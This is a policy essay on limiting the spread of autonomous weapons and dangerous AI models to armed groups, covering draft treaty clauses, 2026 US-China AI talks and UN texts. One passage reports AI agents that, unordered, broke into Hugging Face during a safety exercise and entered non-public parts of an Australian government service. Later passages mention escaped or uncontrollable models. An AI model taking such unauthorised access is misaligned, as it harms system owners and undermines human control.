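Narrow definitions are also easy to sidestep. Before the First World War, European states had outlawed poison gas released from projectiles. In 1915 Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres, which was technically allowed. Similarly, if drones that choose their own targets were banned, a supplier could put the targeting software on a laptop in the militia's truck. The ban on blinding lasers avoids this problem by covering lasers "specifically designed" to blind, whatever their power, and states have kept to it so far. A rule about software designed to pick human targets could copy that wording, but a militia can retrain a model for a new purpose more easily than it can convert a laser.

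### Where else a group could go

In 2023, Lamberth and Scharre thought that trying to "bottle up" AI was unlikely to succeed because the technology is so widespread. They saw more promise in controlling the chips needed to train the largest models. Even imperfect controls might work, since anyone evading them would need thousands of chips. The controls would stop working once a trained model got out, since running a copy takes far fewer chips.

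By their own figures, the computing needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021, a total drop of about 4,000-fold. In 2023 they cited lags of 14 and 15 months before open versions of two well-known models appeared, while Epoch AI put the average lag at four months in 2026.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a more ambitious plan for keeping dangerous AI from terrorists. They would track high-end chips and stop smuggling, protect the weights of the most advanced models, and build safeguards into the models. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts their worry about attacks but thinks that trying to deny access permanently would be ineffective and threaten freedom. She separates policies aimed at the most advanced models from those aimed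 at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to hack a power grid. The most advanced models need ever more computing, so governments can watch the few companies able to train them, but a fixed capability gets cheaper to build every year. She compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of it.

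Toner calls the delay before a capability spreads an adaptation buffer, and would use it to prepare. Hospitals and power companies could strengthen their networks during that time. She supports limited efforts to lengthen the buffer, and suspects that many advocates of non-proliferation want little more than this. She admits that very fast progress might leave too little time. That concern looks justified, since open models have already caught up within months at some cyber tasks.

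The share of harm that would happen even with a pact therefore depends on the period considered. A pact to withhold a new cyber capability might be worth having for the first six months after the capability appears, when almost nobody else offers it, and pointless after two years. Negotiators could give such a pact an expiry date and a list of covered capabilities that changes as open models improve.

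Chinese open models are already a substitute for American ones. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* counts more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models and over 180,000 models derived from them. A pact between American companies would therefore accomplish little unless China joined. Even then, it could cover only later models, because nobody can recall the ones already downloaded.

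### A promise not to transfer

A first clause might read: "No party shall supply autonomous weapons or target-selection software, directly or through others, to any armed group outside a state's forces, or help such a group make them." It follows Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty but extends its ban on assistance to cover armed groups. Since 2001, Security Council Resolution 1373 has required states to cut off the supply of weapons to terrorists, so the clause would mainly affect groups that some governments do not call terrorists.

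The clause would cover an intelligence officer who gave a militia a drone with targeting software. It probably wouldn't have covered Turkey's transfer of the Kargu-2, because the recipient was Libya's UN-backed government, even though armed groups fought on its side. A sponsor could also claim that its proxy is a government. Iran, which accepted a Houthi ambassador in 2019, could say it was helping the state of Yemen.

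Verification would start with weapons captured on the battlefield. Investigators could examine them and trace their parts, as they have done in Iraq, Syria and Libya, without any state opening its arsenal to inspectors. But they would also need to show what the software did and who installed it. Lamberth and Scharre point out that a state can update software after inspectors leave. A supplier could similarly give a militia a piloted drone, which the clause allows, and send targeting software a month later.

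Their remedy is to regulate features that outsiders can see. Governments that fear swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, with or without AI. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. A ban on giving any armed drone to any armed group would be simple, and Lamberth and Scharre find that states have generally kept simple bans better in wartime than rules with exceptions. But sponsors would have to give up much more. If giving up all armed drones raised *b* from 3 to 7 in the two-supplier example while the harm stayed at 6, the suppliers would no longer want the pact.

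Someone would also have to publish the findings. A UN panel could do this as long as no permanent member vetoed the renewal of its mandate, as Russia did with the panel of experts on North Korea. A group of willing governments could do it instead, but the accused would call the group biased.

### A duty to secure

A second clause could follow Resolution 1540's rules on protecting dangerous materials: "Each party shall protect listed weapons and models against theft, and shall require its companies to do so." The list could include stocks of autonomous weapons and the weights of models above an agreed level of cyber ability.

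Rivals have an interest in one another's security. Washington would like Chinese companies to be able to stop gangs from stealing their models, but perhaps not to stop American spies, and Beijing would want the same of American companies. The two goals conflict because RAND's highest security level is meant to stop leading states as well as criminals. After 1991, though, the United States did help a former rival with security. It paid to secure and dismantle nuclear weapons in the former Soviet Union because it feared loose warheads more than it valued Russian weakness.

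Checking compliance with the duty would be awkward, because a visitor who learns how a company guards its weights also learns how to steal them. Lamberth and Scharre quote Coe and Vaynman's more general point that the transparency needed to prove compliance may also expose weaknesses a rival could exploit. A government could instead have its own auditors test its companies and report only the security level each had reached, but the rival would have to trust the auditors. Lamberth and Scharre hope that methods for checking software without revealing its contents will eventually help. Toner is hopeful about similar features built into chips, at least for checking an agreement between the United States and China, though they need much more technical work.

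Open release is the hardest part. A duty to protect a model's weights makes no sense if the company may publish them the next day, so the parties would have to ban publication above some level or delay it. A ban would hurt Beijing more than Washington, so a delay would be easier to ask for, and Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 could be the starting point.

Fujimoto and Benz use the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as a warning. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a large secret weapons programme for years. Governments have never managed to add formal verification to the convention, which Fujimoto and Benz blame on the mix of state and private laboratories, the worldwide spread of research skills, and the fact that most of the technology has peaceful uses. They expect AI to be even harder to verify, because software is intangible and changes quickly.

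One proposal would limit the computing power that states use to develop military AI, leaving civilian AI alone. That might help slow an arms race between great powers, but it would do little to slow the spread to armed groups. A limit low enough to cover a model that recognises vehicles would also cover the work of university students. Inspectors would also have to decide which computers counted as military when companies sell the same model to armies and offices.

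### A duty to report theft or loss

A third clause might require any party that learns of the theft, copying or loss of a listed item to tell the others within three days and say what the item can do. Maas argues that many military uses of AI will remain prone to "normal accidents", failures that occur in complex systems even when people run them carefully. If so, the parties should expect some losses even if they all meet their duty to secure listed items.

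Rivals have accepted duties of this kind before. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster led within months to a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents.

A report is useful as a warning. If someone steals a model that can attack networks, the adaptation buffer shrinks without the defenders knowing. A prompt report would let them repair flaws early and watch for attacks that resemble the model's work. Reporting a captured drone might only tell the enemy that the drone was worth examining, so armies would probably insist on excluding battlefield losses.

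No inspector can verify that a model has not been stolen. A Swedish power station detected radiation from Chernobyl before Moscow admitted the accident, but a copied file leaves no trace that a neighbouring country could measure. The owner may not know about the theft either. Each government would first need a law requiring companies to report thefts to it, and the companies would worry about lawsuits and their share price. A theft might be discovered only when the model turned up elsewhere, perhaps a year later. Even then, the accused government could say, perhaps truthfully, that it had not known.

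### The fear of helping the enemy

Many governments refuse to limit military AI because they suspect a less scrupulous enemy would ignore the limit. The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026) quotes the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, who called this a "prisoner's dilemma". Its author, Mark Tsagas, thinks the same fear lies behind the long dispute over how to define autonomous weapons.

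This fear has some historical support. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by James Morrow of violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Morrow found that "unilateral restraint is rare" and that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. The same pattern can help pacts work, because a government that knows its enemy will respond in kind has a reason to comply.

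States fear cheating most when an agreement limits their own weapons. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines which agreements between two rivals in an AI race would least increase the first defector's chance of winning. By that standard, a promise not to arm militias is relatively safe. A state that secretly breaks it gets a stronger proxy, but its rival keeps all its own forces and can start arming proxies again within weeks. By contrast, a state that secretly breaks a limit on its own AI might gain a lead its rival cannot overcome.

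Some governments, however, rely heavily on proxies for their defence. Iran has used Hezbollah and the Houthis to threaten enemies whose armies are much stronger than its own, so the promise would in effect limit Tehran's own weapons. The United States might also object. It armed Kurdish-led fighters in Syria against the Islamic State, and a ban on supplying any armed group would have kept targeting software from them.

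Fujimoto and Benz also report two broader criticisms of arms control. The first is that successful agreements may make war more likely by weakening the balance of power that restrains states. This is a weak objection to a pact about militias, which barely affect the balance between the United States and China. The second is that agreements are futile because they do not change conflicting interests. That seems right about drones for proxies, since one side often wants the other to suffer the losses they cause, but wrong about criminals who might black out a city in either country.

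Fujimoto and Benz concede that it may be too early for AI arms control, and they point to Cold War confidence-building measures as another tool. They also want experts from rival countries to work out shared definitions and verification methods, as scientists did at the Pugwash Conferences, which helped reduce the role of nuclear arms. Maas also thinks such expert communities can bring about arms control. But even if scientists agree on how to measure a model's cyber ability, they may have no influence over a government that wants its proxy to win.

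A duty to report theft would fit among those confidence-building measures. It would not require governments to give up weapons or let foreign inspectors into their laboratories, so fear of an enemy gives them little reason to refuse it. A government might still refuse because it did not want to admit a theft.

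## What the United States, China and Russia have put on the table

In September 2026 the United States and China promised to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The promise is the closest they have come to a duty to report theft or loss. However, they have not published a definition of an incident, and it is unclear whether a stolen model would count.

Officials from the two countries have discussed the spread of AI and its military use, but almost always separately. When they mention non-state actors, they usually mean criminals or terrorists exploiting general-purpose models, and on military use they say that a person should make the decision to attack. Neither discussion has covered armed groups obtaining autonomous weapons or target recognition.

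A promise that both governments published carries more weight than a topic one official hoped to raise or his account of a private meeting.

| Date | Step | Subject | What it amounted to |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | US-China talks in Geneva | AI risks in general | A meeting with no joint statement |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons | Military use | A commitment by both presidents |
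| May 2026 | Protocol on non-state actors | Spread of general-purpose models | An American announcement |
| September 2026 | SI Dialogue and incident channel | AI risks in general | A promise that both governments published |
| September 2026 | Cyber and biological capabilities reaching non-state actors | Spread of general-purpose models | A possible topic, named by an American official |
| 19 November 2026 | Humans in major military decisions | Military use | An American account of a private conversation |
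| 19 November 2026 | US-China-Russia declaration | Spread of nuclear weapons | A promise of dialogue by three presidents |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They compared approaches to AI risk and issued no joint statement. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their technology.

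That November, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media reports that a Biden administration memorandum had already barred using AI to get around existing launch procedures, and that China had resisted making a public declaration until then.

This is still the firmest commitment on military AI that the two countries have made. Neither government was known to want a computer to make that decision, so they gave up little, and the commitment is weak evidence that they would accept limits on weapons they do want to use. It also applies only to their own arsenals.

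### The protocol that Bessent announced in May

During President Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary and lead American official on relations with China, told CNBC that the two governments would discuss AI. According to Semafor, he wanted them to agree on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne describes a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models.

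A company that wants to stop a gang from obtaining a model has to guard the weights. To stop the gang from exploiting the model, it also has to monitor its paying customers, because a criminal can misuse a chatbot without possessing it. Neither precaution works for a model whose weights are already public.

Officials' immediate worry was that criminals or terrorists would use Anthropic's Mythos to disrupt the financial system, which helps explain why a finance ministry took the lead on a security problem. Bessent said the Treasury had been working with the 11 largest American banks to make sure they fixed the flaws in their software.

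Bessent doubted there would be any talks on AI if China were ahead. He said the United States would put in "US best practices, US values" and then spread them around the world. China would have little part in writing such rules.

The American side announced the protocol, but it is hard to find among the summit's official results. Telegraph India's *White House fact sheet on Donald Trump’s China visit highlights Iran deal* lists aircraft, beef, poultry, rare earths and a shared goal of denuclearising North Korea, but nothing on AI. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from China's Fudan University, does credit the meeting with a more pragmatic approach to AI issues.

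In May the models that worried Bessent were closed and American, so Washington could have achieved much of what a protocol was meant to do by talking to a few companies at home. By mid-September anyone could download GLM-5.3, the Chinese model that Anthropic considered comparable to Mythos Preview at building attacks. A protocol would now have to bind Chinese companies that publish their weights. Bessent seems to have recognised this, since he said before the next talks that he expected them to cover both open- and closed-weight models (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*).

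### New York and Washington in September

Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York on the weekend of 19–20 September. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported only that the two men had discussed issues relating to AI. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) includes both accounts, though its headline presents the American proposal as a joint one.

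Xi then visited Washington, and this time the two governments' accounts matched. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the countries had established a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, would hold the next exchange by November, and would set up a communication channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports the same points. Both governments committed only to keep talking and to open the channel. The agreed sentences on AI do not mention armed groups or weapons.

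The two governments differed over the name. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" or SI. China's foreign ministry said only that it attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Beijing kept calling the talks the AI Dialogue. The difference is minor, but the White House reported an agreement where China had only been polite, which is a reason for caution when reading Bessent's account of the November summit.

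Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports Bessent's view that future talks could address two critical threats: AI agents that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. This is the clearest sign in the talks that Washington sees the spread of dangerous AI as a shared problem, but it was only an American suggestion for what the talks could cover. It also concerned what general-purpose models can teach or do, so it would not obviously cover a militia's drone that recognises trucks.

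Separately from the AI channel, the governments agreed on the same trip to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

### What would count as an incident?

Some people compared the new channel with the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what a government should do when it received an alert.

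Two incidents over the summer did much to bring about the channel. Hundreds of agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and OpenAI said that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. Nobody had ordered either intrusion. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asked what would happen if an agent got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure in the same way. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports his worry that neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

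American specialists interviewed by VOA mostly had similar accidents in mind. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge, a consultancy, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent getting unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson added deliberate attacks that use AI, and thought an incident touching nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

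The differences matter for the spread of AI. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital during a test, everyone would want the channel used. If a gang stole the weights of a closed American model, whether to use the channel would depend on the definition. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, listed "a stolen model?" first among the cases he thought the text needed to settle. American officials might hesitate to tell China that a powerful model had been stolen, since Chinese intelligence officers might look for a copy themselves.

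Bessent described the channel as a way for each side to report serious incidents involving its own models. A company's decision to publish its model's weights would probably never count as an incident, although publication spreads a model further than theft could. A militia's new drone probably would not count either, because a recognition model that a hobbyist retrained belongs to neither government nor any leading company.

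Triolo pointed out that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. The governments could set up a phone line fairly quickly, but without reporting rules, a government willing to warn the other might not have heard about the incident from the company. Triolo thought the channel could be useful in tense periods but would last only if both sides protected sensitive information.

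### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between them. The article does not mention non-state actors, his main concern in May.

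Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not be autonomous for major military actions, and later that no major military operation should start unless a human is involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) includes all three versions.

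Taken literally, the first version would rule out a great deal. Both navies have guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a person may be too slow, and each time one does, a machine has made a military decision. The version about major operations would barely restrict autonomous weapons, because a general who orders an offensive has been involved even if his drones then choose every target themselves. It is more believable, though, since neither government has shown any sign of giving up automatic defences.

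The Chinese account is even vaguer. According to Xinhua's report of the meeting, published by Global Times (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This is consistent with Bessent's account, since human control of AI presumably includes military AI. But the report does not mention military decisions, and it describes something Xi called for, whereas Bessent described something both men had agreed on.

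Trump gave a third account, telling Fox News that both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent may have accurately reported a private exchange that the Chinese summary left out, or he may have turned a general remark by Xi into a military commitment. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which. More than a week after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

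Even the broadest version of the reported agreement would do little to limit the spread of military AI. If both armies gave up autonomous weapons, there would be fewer for thieves to steal or militias to capture, and a norm against them might make other suppliers more cautious. But the agreement has no rule about transfers, so a government could keep humans in charge of its own forces and still sell autonomous drones to someone else.

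In the same interview, Bessent discussed the spread of AI as a matter of competition. He said American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. In May he had presented best practices agreed with China as a way to keep powerful models from criminals. By November he seemed to be relying on better American models, though he may want both.

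### The declaration by the three presidents

Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on the same day. Their joint declaration, published in full by Global Times as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), is short enough to summarise completely. The three presidents committed to reforming the UN, planned to increase supplies of refined petroleum products, and objected to abuses of jurisdiction by the International Criminal Court. They also repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and "preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons".

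The declaration does not mention AI. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reported that the leaders had also pledged closer cooperation on AI, but if they did, they made that pledge elsewhere.

The declaration set no date or format even for the nuclear dialogue. Putin told reporters that the declaration did not set ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to HeadTopics' *US Russia China Sign Symbolic Peace Declaration at Shenzhen Summit* (2026). The same article reports that Charles Schumer, the Democratic leader in the US Senate, called the summit a historic embarrassment.

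Still, the three presidents were willing to put a shared concern about proliferation in writing, though only for nuclear weapons. The United States and China have also named specific countries. In May, by the White House's account, Trump and Xi confirmed their goal of denuclearising North Korea, and in September they agreed that Iran could never have a nuclear weapon. There is no comparable statement about military AI in either country.

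Of the three powers, Russia faces the most specific accusation of passing drone technology to a sanctioned state, and it has a veto in the Security Council. Yet it is not part of the SI Dialogue, and the three-power declaration does not cover drones. If the United States and China agreed to keep target recognition software from North Korea, Russia would still be free to supply it.

### Did the November round take place?

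The September agreement called for another exchange by November. It is unclear whether one took place, partly because the governments have been vague about dates. On 8 October a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, suggested asking the responsible department, Wallstreetcn reported. By 17 November the governments had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes.

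The only specific date comes from the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, which reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed a meeting on 27 November. It described the September talks between He and Bessent as the first round and said the two countries were preparing the second through their trade consultations. Their teams had discussed the agenda and participants online and in person.

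No record of the meeting has turned up. That is only weak evidence that it was cancelled, since Xinhua said almost nothing about AI after the September round either. The governments may also count the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange, which is how the Korea Times interpreted the White House's promise in September. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where tariffs are likely to take up much of their time.

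*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* gives the best indication of what the Chinese side wanted to discuss. It was published by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, and cites people involved in the Chinese negotiations. Yuyuan Tantian expected the two sides to work on common standards for grading AI risks, beginning with what makes a risk major. It also expected them to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what would happen to a side that failed to report. The article asked for other countries to have a voice. Its examples of incidents were runaway and escaped models, and it did not mention weapons or armed groups.

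### Supporters and doubters in Washington

Opinion in Washington on AI talks with China doesn't strictly follow party lines. When Semafor asked senators about the talks in May, James Lankford, a Republican, supported them because the two countries lead in AI and need some international agreement on its limits. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to the idea but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought the talks would probably involve the theft of intellectual property.

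Blumenthal's objection has some merit for the testing work that Bessent described. A laboratory that explains how it tests a model for hacking ability may have to reveal which attacks it thinks possible, and perhaps how well its own safeguards work. Chan suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes. An incident channel is safer in this respect, since a government can warn that an agent has escaped without explaining how it was built.

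Trump supports the talks within limits. He has resisted calls to slow down AI development because he thinks a slowdown would help China catch up, and VOA reports that he does not want to share the American lead. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in that lead allows him to approve the talks. If so, his support could weaken as Chinese models improve, just when an agreement would matter more.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, sees a similar difficulty on the Chinese side. He argues that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits now. He thinks the September summit might already have achieved nearly as much as the relationship allows, though talks could still help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. Chan called an arms control treaty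 for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Leaders of American AI companies have been calling for the United States and China to coordinate on safety standards, Curi and Caputo report, while the US administration has flatly rejected the industry's calls to slow down. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University proposes more modest talks in which each country would explain what it fears from advanced AI and what it can do at home to reduce the danger.

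The administration has also made its own talks harder. According to the Bloomberg report in Mint, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November chip rule that China denounced days before the summit. Bessent's department was offering Beijing cooperation on AI risks while drafting the restrictions Beijing most resented. He saw no contradiction, and told CNBC that requiring a human in major military operations had nothing to do with competition. That is reasonable for a rule about launching attacks, but much less convincing for a protocol on open-weight models, because Chinese companies' models are part of the competition.

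### What Beijing wants

Chinese officials have praised the talks but said little about their content. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called them an "important pathway" for AI that benefits everyone, but added that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. That position appeals to the many countries outside the SI Dialogue and gives Beijing a way to resist rules that Washington writes and spreads around the world.

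On 13 November Foreign Minister Wang Yi asked American visitors in Beijing for wider cooperation, including on science and AI. *Trung Quốc - Mỹ tìm kiếm hướng hợp tác trong lĩnh vực AI* (Minh Phương, 2026) reports that he also opposed politicising relations and defining security too broadly, which is China's usual complaint about chip controls. Beijing thinks access to technology and safety should be discussed together, whereas Washington wants to discuss safety without reopening its export rules.

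Chinese scholars make the connection openly. Wu Xinbo, dean of the Institute of International Studies at Fudan University, told Global Times that the presidents had already reached a consensus on a range of issues and that working teams should now put it into practice. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing research institute, said the two sides had to manage differences such as the chip rule, and that the United States should take concrete steps to deal with the problems it had created. Both were speaking to a state-run newspaper about relations in general, so their remarks are better evidence of Beijing's priorities than of what scholars would propose on AI.

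China also rejects a slowdown. In September its foreign ministry called for the "open and inclusive development of AI" and said that American companies that wanted to slow down were fear-mongering. The word "open" matters because a protocol that kept Chinese open-weight models from non-state actors would have to delay or prevent some of their releases. Nothing Chinese officials have said in public suggests they would agree to this. Z.ai, however, held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, which shows that a Chinese company can accept a short delay.

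### Is the spread of military AI on the agenda?

Part of the problem is on the table between the United States and China, though not under the name of military AI. A general-purpose model counts as military AI when an armed group uses it to attack a power station, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has twice raised the danger of such groups getting these capabilities. China has agreed to discuss AI risks, a topic broad enough to include this one. Neither government has published a promise to withhold AI models from anyone.

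The rest of military AI does not seem to be on the agenda. The published record contains nothing about autonomous weapons or target recognition reaching armed groups, or about a state supplying them to its proxies or to a sanctioned government. As Bessent describes it, the Shenzhen agreement covers how the two armies make decisions, so it would not stop such a transfer.

The choice of negotiators is one reason. Bessent and He Lifeng are economic officials, and the trade talks have served as the framework for the AI talks. They are well placed to discuss banks and technology companies, but neither is responsible for drones. The two militaries meet separately, and did so in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, at the same time as the summit. Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026) describes discussions of safety at sea and in the air, and does not mention AI.

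Interests matter too. Both powers sell arms, and the United States has supplied weapons to groups fighting in other countries' wars, so a ban on transfers would restrict them more than their promise about nuclear launches did. But a simpler explanation may be that both governments tend to take up a danger after seeing it happen, and nobody has yet proved that an armed group attacked with an autonomous weapon. The May protocol followed the discovery of what Mythos could do to banks, and the incident channel followed break-ins by OpenAI's agents. The Security Council likewise adopted Resolution 1540 less than three months after Abdul Qadeer Khan's confession.

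## What the United Nations and the military AI summits say about non-state actors

Washington and Beijing do not seem to have discussed how to keep autonomous weapons from armed groups. Diplomats have discussed it at the United Nations and at three summits on military AI, where they have mostly expressed concern and sometimes recommended precautions. The usual forum for autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose only binding rules against supplying armed groups cover mines and blinding lasers.

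| Text | What it contains on spread | Force |
|---|---|---|
| CCW laser protocol, 1995 | No transfer of blinding lasers to any state or non-state entity | Binding duty |
| CCW amended mines protocol, 1996 | No transfer of mines except to authorised state bodies | Binding duty |
| CCW guiding principles, 2019 | Weigh the risks of acquisition by terrorists and of proliferation | Recommended practice |
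| US-led Political Declaration, 2023 | Nothing on transfers | None |
| Seoul summit's Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Keep harmful military AI from "irresponsible actors" | Recommended practice |
| General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, 2025 | Proliferation to non-state actors | Stated concern |
| CCW experts' draft, December 2025 | No transfer of autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully | Draft duty, not in force |

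### Principles, resolutions and summits

In 2019 the CCW's members endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. One asks states that develop or buy such weapons to consider physical security, protection against hacking, the risk that terrorist groups will acquire them and the risk of proliferation. The principle therefore covers theft as well as deliberate transfer. But a state can consider these risks and still sell the weapons, and it does not have to disclose its conclusions. That may be why the United States, Russia, China and Israel all accepted the principle.

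United Nations General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons have mentioned non-state actors since the first one in 2023. In the 2025 resolution, the Assembly was "concerned" about proliferation, "including to unauthorized recipients and non-State actors". "Unauthorized recipients" could also cover a sanctioned government. The concern about proliferation appears in the preamble, which gives the Assembly's reasons for acting. In the numbered paragraphs, the Assembly encourages more talks, urges the CCW's members to finish their work and puts the subject on the next year's agenda. It does not ask any government to limit the spread of these weapons, and such a request would only have been a recommendation.

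The Assembly has passed separate resolutions on AI in the military domain since December 2024. They led to the 2025 report on governments' views and the informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. These resolutions, too, are only recommendations.

The United States launched its Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI in February 2023, and more than 50 governments had endorsed it by the end of 2024. These governments promise to review the legality of their systems, test them, be able to switch them off, and train their staff. A government could keep all these promises and still give an autonomous drone to a militia. China and Russia have not endorsed the declaration.

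The REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits began in The Hague that same month. About 60 governments, including those of the United States and China, endorsed a call to action that focused on responsible use. The hosts did not invite Russia.

The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, came closest to addressing non-proliferation. Its Blueprint for Action stresses the need for control and security measures to stop "irresponsible actors" from acquiring and misusing harmful military AI. The same paragraph adds that these measures should not undermine fair access to AI's civilian benefits. A West African government could quote the first provision against a state that arms insurgents and the second against a supplier that refuses to sell it processors. The text does not define an irresponsible actor, which could be a terrorist organisation, a sanctioned government or a careless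 company. It also does not cover cases where the same free vision model provides both the harmful capability and the civilian benefit.

The Seoul Blueprint also warns against AI helping states or terrorist groups get weapons of mass destruction, which is close to Scott Bessent's worry about general-purpose models. About 60 governments endorsed the Blueprint, but China did not.

Support had fallen by the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending signed its declaration, and that the United States and China did not. According to Reuters, the declaration's 20 principles include human responsibility for weapons and clear chains of command.

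### The elements that experts agreed in September

Under the CCW's consensus rule, a country that dislikes a text can block it alone or let it through by staying silent. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the Dutch foreign minister said that 128 countries had agreed to the experts' text in September. That is the convention's entire membership, so he must have counted countries that simply raised no objection.

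The members had given a Group of Governmental Experts three years to write the main parts of an agreement on the subject, without deciding whether it would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes the group's task: to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature".

Under the December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that nobody could use in compliance with humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. States may keep or transfer the minimum number needed for training and developing countermeasures.

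The clause concerns the weapon, not who receives it. It would stop a state from giving a militia a drone that attacks anything warm within 50 kilometres, because nobody could confine such attacks to soldiers. It would allow the state to give the militia a weapon like the Harpy, which attacks radars, because a careful user could keep it within the law. It would also allow a piloted drone with target recognition, because that isn't an autonomous weapon. A sponsor that improved the first drone's aim might find it easier to supply legally, even though the militia would become more dangerous.

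The draft treats armed groups as users of weapons. Humanitarian law binds all parties to a conflict, so a rebel commander who launches an autonomous weapon has to follow the same rules as an army. The draft does not mention the risks of theft or of terrorists acquiring the weapons, though the CCW's members included both in the 2019 principles.

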